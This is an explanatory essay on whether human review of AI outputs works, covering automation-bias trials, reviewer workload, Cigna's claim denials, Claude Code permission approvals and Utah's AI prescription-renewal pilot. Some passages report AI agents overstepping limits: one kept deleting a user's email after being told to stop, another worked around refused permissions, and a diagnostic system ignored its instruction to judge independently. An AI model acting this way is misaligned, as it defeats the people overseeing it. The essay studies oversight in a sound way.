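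The payments may have affected the result, because participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and nothing extra for being fair. The generic model also predicted performance somewhat more accurately, at about 91% compared with 85%. But employers and banks have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. With that data, an officer could see that she overrides the system mainly for applicants from her own country, and correct for it.

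### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's, so that its recommendation doesn't anchor their judgment. A doctor who has already read "abnormal" listens for a murmur. If she forms her own view first, she can compare it with the recommendation. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing. Green considers them promising, and in 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that they could reduce overreliance on AI.

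The heart-sound trial also tested this remedy. Half the participants classified each recording unaided, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted that judging first would help people override bad advice, but overall it made no difference. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

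The judging-first group's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so people in that group lost accuracy when they revised. The mismatched display can't explain that loss, because they had the same display for both answers. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes, because they had heard that the system was 96% accurate. The expected benefit did not appear at all, but each group had only 24 people, so the reversal in the last block may not hold up in a larger trial.

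In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's opinion first or making their own judgement first. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the 3-point difference could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that most affect a patient.

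Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so seeing its opinion early mostly helped doctors. Their trial therefore tested whether doctors accept good advice more than whether they catch bad advice. Doctors who judged the case first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. Designers can avoid this problem by having the system give its answer before it receives the doctor's.

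These results weaken the case for judging first as a cure for automation bias, but the practice may still be useful. It records how well reviewers do unaided, which an organisation needs to know to tell whether the system is helping them. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may preserve diagnostic skills. If the benefits office had the signing officer judge first, any disagreement with the draft could go to a colleague instead of back to her. That would prevent her from abandoning her own judgement for the system's, which is how the heart-sound group lost its accuracy. Neither trial tested this version.

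Another approach is to tell reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

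The benefit may be smaller with real errors. The researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. If several models shared a misconception, the light would be green and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

### Judging through the system

Answering before seeing the system's output does not by itself make a reviewer's judgement independent in Baum and Laux's sense. They call it complementary intelligence if the person could have reached the same judgement without the system, and hybrid intelligence if the person thinks by means of the system. A radiologist who studies the mammogram and the patient's history, and also looks at the areas an AI tool has flagged, is an example of complementary intelligence.

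Their example of the other kind is a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the doctor can override its priorities or step in when it misses something. After long use, she has learned to recognise danger in the patterns that the system's models pick out. She may disagree with a particular alert, but she still judges the patient partly by those patterns. Even if the hospital asked her to write down her assessment before each alert, the system would have strongly influenced it.

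Suppose an AI system and its reviewer each misjudge 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If the reviewer has come to judge cases the way the system does, both may be wrong in nearly all of the same 10%. Her accuracy is 90% in either situation, so a test that measured only her accuracy would not show that she had stopped being a useful check.

Thinking through a system can still be worthwhile, as it is for the surgeon with the augmented-reality overlay, but it weakens oversight, which Baum and Laux say requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. They suggest adding an overseer elsewhere in the organisation who doesn't use the system every day, or showing operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The traffic light in the doctors' trial is such a benchmark, to the extent that the other models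 are independent.

Long use may also erode the skill that reviewers need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents come to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never learn enough to take over. A benefits officer who has never calculated an income from payslips would find it hard to notice that the system has done it wrongly.

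There is less evidence of lasting skill loss than of deference. The experiments on wrong advice last a single session or a few hours, which is too short for skills to fade. Schlicker and colleagues point to a 2025 colonoscopy study that raised the possibility that doctors lose skills after exposure to AI, but it was observational, so other changes could explain the result. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if users' responses help to train the next model, inattentive approvals could lead it to treat errors as acceptable. Their proposed remedies include training people to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills.

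### Where people and AI do well together

The largest favourable trial was in breast screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

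The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than double reading, which is a safer conclusion than a 12% reduction in interval cancers. AI support also found 29% more cancers at screening and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate of correct all-clears was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports.

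The results support the whole arrangement, in which the AI directs the radiologists' attention and at least one of them still looks at every image. They don't show how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk, and no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The trial measured the final error rate without separating d from f in the formula. That rate may be enough for a health service deciding how to run its screening. England began a still larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

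*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial comparing pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy got worse with the AI in 32 readings, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous AI answer. That is one harmful adoption for every ten wrong answers, a far better record than doctors had in the trials with planted errors.

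One likely reason is that a pathologist can check the answer against the tissue on the slide. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. By that reasoning, a signing officer who can open the payslips should catch more errors than one who sees only a summary. But access to the evidence isn't enough, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study had the mammograms in front of them and still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

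### From the laboratory to the office

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in most working systems. The recommendations were wrong for half of the heart sounds and half of the cases in the trial with flawed ChatGPT advice, whereas 2% of the housing system's refusals were wrong. People who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, so detection rates may be lower in ordinary work. Participants also know that researchers are watching them. Schlicker and colleagues point out that real reviewers get tired and have other things to do.

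Studies could also make people look worse than they are by leaving out help they would normally have. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, while participants in the heart-sound study had only a recording and a few basic facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use static written cases. Doctors normally gather information during a consultation.

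The trials also used AI systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, that are several generations behind the best ones now in use. A better system leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to miss, but the reviewer must also be more skilled to improve its results. Someone who improved the results of a 2024 model may, with the same skill, make those of a 2026 model worse.

An organisation can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring its own reviewers. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes mixing known errors into reviewers' normal work, counting how many they catch and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Over several months, the benefits office could slip 100 faulty drafts into the signing officer's queue and block them from being sent. If she caught 40, the office could estimate d at 40%, plus or minus about ten percentage points. To estimate f, a benefits lawyer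 could re-examine the letters she had overturned. The office could estimate e from a random sample of all the drafts.

The test covers only the kinds of error the office already knows about, because those are the only kinds it can plant. If nobody has noticed that the system misreads back wages, the office won't plant that mistake in any of the 100 drafts. The officer could score well at catching wrong names, dates and totals and still sign the refusals that do the most harm.

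## Do reviewers have the time, information and authority to say no?

The people in those experiments could look at the case, had time to think and were free to reject the AI system's answer. Reviewers at work may have none of these advantages. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions and attention, and intentions that suit the job.

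### The four conditions

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give this power, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the benefits office's signing officer spotted the back wages and clicked "reject", but the software still sent the letter at midnight, her "reject" button would be a pseudo-option. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a real case in which a safety researcher told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several permission requests, but the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could no longer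 tell whether it still respected the limit.

Suppose instead that the reject button works, but the officer sees only the letter and a one-line summary of the applicant's income. She now lacks epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Users of coding agents often have this problem. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and a few reports involved both problems. Something went wrong in every case, so the reports can't show how often asking for approval prevents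 damage.

Self-control means that the reviewer can decide what to do and then do it, which includes keeping her mind on the task. An exhausted officer may have the payslips open and a working reject button, and still read the same line three times without taking it in. The job itself may also make it hard to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person can't help daydreaming.

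Finally, the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. An officer who knows that a letter is wrong may still sign it if her bonus depends on how many she clears. A reviewer acting in good faith can also have conflicting aims. In another of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a manager must choose the best job candidates and also check the hiring system for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable on paper, the manager can't do both parts of the job well.

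Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible for reducing the risk. An officer who could not have known about the back wages therefore isn't morally responsible for missing them, even if she signed the letter. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a particular job requires.

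### How many reviewers a system needs

A shortage of time can undermine these conditions, though time is not a separate one. Someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning can't learn much about it, and if she has only a split second to override, she may have no causal power either.

Whether an organisation has enough reviewers is a matter of arithmetic:

reviewers needed = outputs per day × minutes per output ÷ working minutes per reviewer per day

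Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each one takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take about 833 hours a day. If reviewers work seven hours a day, the organisation needs about 119 of them, without allowing for holidays, sickness, training or second opinions. If it employs five, they have 12.6 seconds per output. In that time a reviewer may notice a missing name, but cannot open an applicant's file and add up her payslips.

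The five reviewers could instead check 420 outputs a day properly and leave the other 9,580 unchecked. Sterz and colleagues suggest using software to select which outputs a person should see, for example by filtering out hiring decisions that were obviously fair. This gives the reviewers time to think, but the review then depends on the filter. If the filter treats a large payment as regular income, as the housing system does, the back-wages letters will never reach a reviewer.

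In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops run at nearly this pace. Participants with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there for undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers studied how people experienced the task, so the results don't show which approach catches the most errors.

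The five-minute figure is also an assumption, and an organisation can make its staffing look adequate by choosing a smaller one. A fairer way to set it is to time experienced staff on a mix of easy and difficult cases, with the full file in front of them.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to report on claim reviews at Cigna, a large American health insurer. They found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denials for the mismatches in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

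Cigna disputes this account. In a public reply, it describes PxDx as simple code matching that involves no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that because the review comes after treatment, no patient is denied care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It adds that doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

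Patients suing the company allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the program denied claims without any real involvement by a doctor. No court has decided whether this is true. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed one of their three legal claims and allowed some of the patients to pursue the other two. At this stage, Courthouse News explains, a judge considers only whether a legal claim is plausible. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

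Even by Cigna's own description, the doctors have limited information. They can confirm that a diagnosis code doesn't match the company's policy, and an experienced doctor might do that quickly and accurately. But former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records. Without the records, a doctor would struggle to find out that a patient needed the test for a reason missing from the claim, however long she spent on it.

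Another investigation, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), describes a reviewer who did open the records. Debby Day decided whether to accept nurses' recommendations to refuse payment. Her position was much like the signing officer's, although the recommendations came from people. Day said she caught serious errors. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan when the patient had injured a hip. She also worked more slowly than most of her colleagues. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan and warned that she could lose her job if she didn't raise her productivity score.

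Cigna spreadsheets from early 2022 allotted four minutes to each request for prior approval of treatment. Day and other doctors understood this as a maximum, while Cigna said it was the average time its doctors took. The company called Day a disgruntled former employee and said its doctors' pay did not depend on their speed or on how many claims they denied. Day also said that when she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, nobody would tell her. If she is right, Cigna gave its doctors monthly figures on their output but not on their errors.

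### Polish job centres

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort all unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the third had less chance of getting any. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

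A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, which gave the counsellor some influence over the score. But the software restricted the choices. For a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, the counsellor had to fit the person's reply into one of 22 preset answers. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options to stop people from manipulating their scores. Hiding them also made it harder for people to notice when the counsellor had chosen the wrong answer.

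AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government later moved to scrap it. These percentages don't measure how often counsellors changed a profile, but they are a reason to interpret any such count cautiously. Where most staff dislike the system, a counsellor who leaves a profile unchanged may disagree with it but lack the time or confidence to challenge it.

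### Permission requests from AI agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's own data from real use. The figure leaves out many actions that no longer require a request. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or turned off requests for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

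Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, also shows the effect of repetition. Partway through a coding session, each of the 1,053 testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because a mistake in the test environment would do them no harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated check.

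Yan found much better results for human approval in an academic experiment with 113people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The group with rules let through 148 of 245 actions that went beyond the request, or about 60%. The group that reviewed every action blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies that it stopped about 60%.

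Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious, and 18 requests are too few to produce the fatigue seen in long coding sessions. Everyday actions such as spending money are easier to understand than commands. An approval was also not always a mistake, because a user might welcome an action she hadn't requested.

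### What an approval rate can prove

A 97% approval rate alone isn't evidence of rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would have the same rate if 3% of the requests deserved rejection. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing two possible explanations for reviewers approving most outputs unchanged: the system may be very good, or the review may be ceremonial.

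Three hypothetical signing officers could each approve 98% of the same 50,000 letters, of which 1,000 are faulty, yet catch very different numbers of faulty letters. The first reads the payslips and rejects exactly the 1,000 faulty letters. The second rejects every fiftieth letter without reading any, and so stops about 20 faulty letters and 980 correct ones. The third makes an honest effort and stops 400 faulty letters and 600 correct ones.

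The approval rate becomes more useful once someone has independently measured the system's error rate. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the outputs they reject, so if they reject a share r of all outputs and a share e is wrong, they catch at most r/e of the errors. An officer who rejects 0.5% of letters when 2% are faulty catches at most a quarter of the faulty ones. At Cigna, this calculation would require an independent count of how many of the claims PxDx flagged should have been paid.

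A low approval rate doesn't prove much either because, as Green argues, people tend to override the wrong outputs. A reviewer who knew her managers were worried about rubber-stamping might even look for a few letters to reject.

### Testing whether review is real

Neely proposes planting errors in a reviewer's normal work, which would measure the share she catches. Anthropic's results suggest planting some of them late in a shift, since a test early in the shift could miss the effect of fatigue. The benefits office should also check what happens after the officer rejects a letter. If a supervisor routinely reverses her decision, or the software sends the letter anyway, applicants don't benefit from the errors she catches.

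Planted errors can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, but an audit of approvals might. The office could give a benefits lawyer the files behind 500 randomly chosen letters that the officer signed, and ask the lawyer to decide each claim from scratch. If the officer were catching 80% of the faulty letters, the lawyer should find about two wrong refusals. If the lawyer found ten, the signed letters would be about as inaccurate as the system's unreviewed drafts, suggesting that she was catching very few errors. With such small numbers, chance could account for part of the difference, so the office would need to repeat the audit or use a larger sample.

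The lawyer should review rejected letters as well as approved ones, ideally mixed together and without knowing what the officer decided. This tests the quality of the overrides, which counting them can't do. The officer's reasons would help too, because "Payment in March was back wages" shows that she opened the payslips, whereas "looks wrong" could apply to any letter.

Review times are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. If the officer spends 40 seconds on an applicant with one steady salary and the same time on one with three employers and a gap in her payslips, she probably isn't checking the second application properly. But people also speed up as they gain experience, and a long review time may only mean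 that the officer left the letter open while she did something else.

It is harder to find out whether the organisation penalises refusals. The written policy may tell staff to use their judgement while the office sets a daily target that they can meet only by approving nearly everything. Managers should compare what a reviewer has to do to approve an output with what she has to do to reject it. Sterz and colleagues point out that a duty to explain decisions could make reviewers more attentive. But reviewers who have to file a report only when they override the system may let through an output they know is wrong. The office could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons for a random selection of approvals as well. It could also check past warnings and appraisals to see whether careful reviewers have got into trouble for being slow.

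Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations test whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure, instead of accepting a reviewer's presence as proof of control. They recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, a named person responsible for the whole system, and failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop using the system or return to an earlier version. Their paper doesn't test these proposals.

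All these measures can also distort reviewers' work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, an officer who learns that short review times count against her can simply wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve".

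### Redesigning agents and the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that develop AI agents to treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They ask developers to make the first three sets of changes in the table, and organisations that use agents to make the other three. Their position paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment.

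| Proposal | What it involves | What tests show so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer questions about their reasoning, or explicitly verify a consequential step | Mixed results for judging first, from trials of diagnosis rather than agents |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do unasked, review of related actions as a batch, automated checks before a person looks | User-written rules did worse than approval of each action in Yan's experiment; Anthropic's automated check did well, but replaced the person |
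| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, and records of review times, disagreements and requests for evidence | Planted commands revealed lapses in Anthropic's experiment, which did not test any remedy |
| Training | Regular practice without AI, and lessons in spotting errors and one's own fatigue | Doctors with AI training still did worse when given wrong advice |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | The fall in detection over long sessions makes breaks worth trying, but Anthropic did not test them |
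| Role design | Qualified reviewers who don't gain from approving and have no volume targets | Day's account illustrates the problem, but is not a test of the solution |

Yan's result counts against the idea of reserving people's attention for the decisions that matter. Participants could settle a class of actions in advance by choosing "allow" or "never", but for 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved most of the excessive actions. Of the 148 that went through, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Limits might work better if an employer's security team wrote them, as Amazon's approach assumes, but the experiment didn't test that.

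The evidence for batch review is indirect, because the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans doesn't show that users catch more errors in them. A developer could test this by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single request for others, then comparing how many in each group stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues mark some of their monitoring ideas as new. One is to track whether users ask for more information as the stakes rise, on the theory that users who stop asking questions have probably stopped reviewing. Another is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could happen if developers train agents on tired users' approvals.

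They also agree that better explanations and logs would help, but reply that a person still needs attention and skill to use them. A harder objection is that people may not want the changes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove friction. Anthropic reports that users of its automated mode in business accounts submit about 25% more code changes for review, although the most productive users may have been the most likely to adopt it.

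Role separation is especially difficult with agents. Mitchell and colleagues want the person who approves an action to have no stake in its approval, but an agent's user normally wants the task finished. Someone working alone has nobody to ask. A company could send only consequential actions, such as deleting customer records, to a second person. If its agents proposed 200 of these a day and each took five minutes to check, the company would need two or three full-time reviewers who understood the work well enough to refuse.

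## Does approval before release cover what the product does later?

Testing a product thoroughly and then letting it run unchecked is reasonable only if the test shows how the product will behave later. An organisation that can't hire enough capable reviewers may hope to do this, but a product that never fails in testing can still fail a surprising number of times after release.

### What a clean test can show

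Suppose the benefits office picks 250 of the housing system's draft refusals at random, and a benefits lawyer checks them all and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct letters in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, a clean run of 250 would be almost impossible. At 0.1% it would happen 78% of the time, so the lawyer's result can't rule that rate out. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution to

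(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives the following limits with 95% confidence.

| Cases tested, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
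| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A single failure among the 250 cases would raise the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%. Whether 1.2% is tolerable depends on what goes wrong. Wrongly refusing housing support to 1,200 families is far more serious than misspelling 1,200 street names.

The rule also assumes that the cases are representative. The back-wages fault affects 2% of refusals, so a random sample of 250 has less than a 1% chance of missing it. But if the office checks only letters to applicants with one steady salary, it will miss the fault however many it checks.

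The cases must be independent too. If the 250 letters went to only 50 applicants, and any error for one applicant appears in all five of their letters, the office has in effect run only 50 tests. Even if it found no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Finally, the checker has to recognise failures. If she spots only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). After 250 checks that find no failures, a checker who spots 40% of failures can rule out only failure rates above 3%.

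### When later use differs from the test

Suppose the housing system makes no mistakes on the kinds of application in the test, but a tenth of later applications are of a new kind, and it fails on 20% of those. It then fails on 2% of later applications, or 2,000 in 100,000. That is well above the 1,200 that the clean test seemed to allow, even though the test and the arithmetic were done correctly.

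New users can make the system fail more often after release than it did in testing. The office might test it on forms that caseworkers filled in, then open it to applicants typing on their phones, who leave boxes empty and misread questions. Some users may also look for weaknesses on purpose. A failure rate measured on random cases is a poor guide to the chances of an applicant who tries 50 ways of describing the same income until one gets through.

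Inputs can change even if the users don't, for example when a payroll company redesigns its payslips. The office may not notice, because nothing has changed in its own work.

An update to the model is more serious because the 250 clean cases came from a different product. Anthropic's revised classifier for Claude Code, for instance, missed a few attacks that the old one had caught. Rerunning the 250 cases on the new version would show whether it has got worse at them. But if the provider has seen those cases, it may have adjusted the system to pass them, so the office also needs new ones.

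An approval therefore has to specify the users, inputs and version it covers, and somebody has to notice when one of them changes.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried to address these limits by reducing human review in stages. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from the health company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

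A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks it against records of dispensed prescriptions held by the Surescripts network. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

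There was little relevant evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal cited a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood-pressure drug is a different task from treating a new complaint, so the 500 cases are not very representative of it.

The state therefore made physicians check the renewals at first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

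| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | What physicians review | Type of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Case-by-case review |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | After-the-fact review |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | After-the-fact review of a sample |

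Each group of medications in the pilot now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, before it can move to phase two. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state amended the original threshold, which was 250 prescriptions in total. The signed agreement, however, specifies 250 patients. Some accounts of the pilot give that figure as the first threshold, while others give 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

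The amendment is an improvement, because under the old rule the first 250 cases might have been mostly prescriptions for common drugs such as statins, with hardly any for blood thinners. The agreement's list of about 190 drugs has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians will approve well over 2,000 prescriptions in advance. But even if physicians find no failures in a group's 250 cases, the failure rate in that group could still be 1.2%.

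Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence a little. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has said that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misses kidney disease in a patient renewing three drugs, it may get all three renewals wrong, so they are not independent tests.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results that the state published in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that means roughly:

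| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| System recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved on the information available | 22 |
| System passed the case to a physician, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| System passed the case to a physician, who thought it overly cautious | 87 |

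The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. If the second physician had also reviewed the 655 approvals, some might have become disagreements.

The small number of recommendations also makes the 97% uncertain. If it came from 250 recommendations, neither physician would have approved seven or eight of them, and the true rate of unapproved recommendations could plausibly be close to 6%. Those recommendations are not necessarily dangerous, since a physician who asks for a recent blood test before approving may find that it is normal.

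The larger weakness is that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, neither the AI nor the reviewing physician would know about it, and they would agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, including kidney function, a recent pregnancy and a note that another doctor had stopped the drug. Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies dispensed. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not require it, partly because many people have no regular doctor and a requirement might cut them off from the service.

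According to the memorandum, nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the system. Current users may be healthier, or better at answering its questions, than the patients who would use it if it became routine. Or they may be sicker people who can't get an appointment. Either way, the failure rate could change as the service grows.

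About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. A third party hired to attack the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

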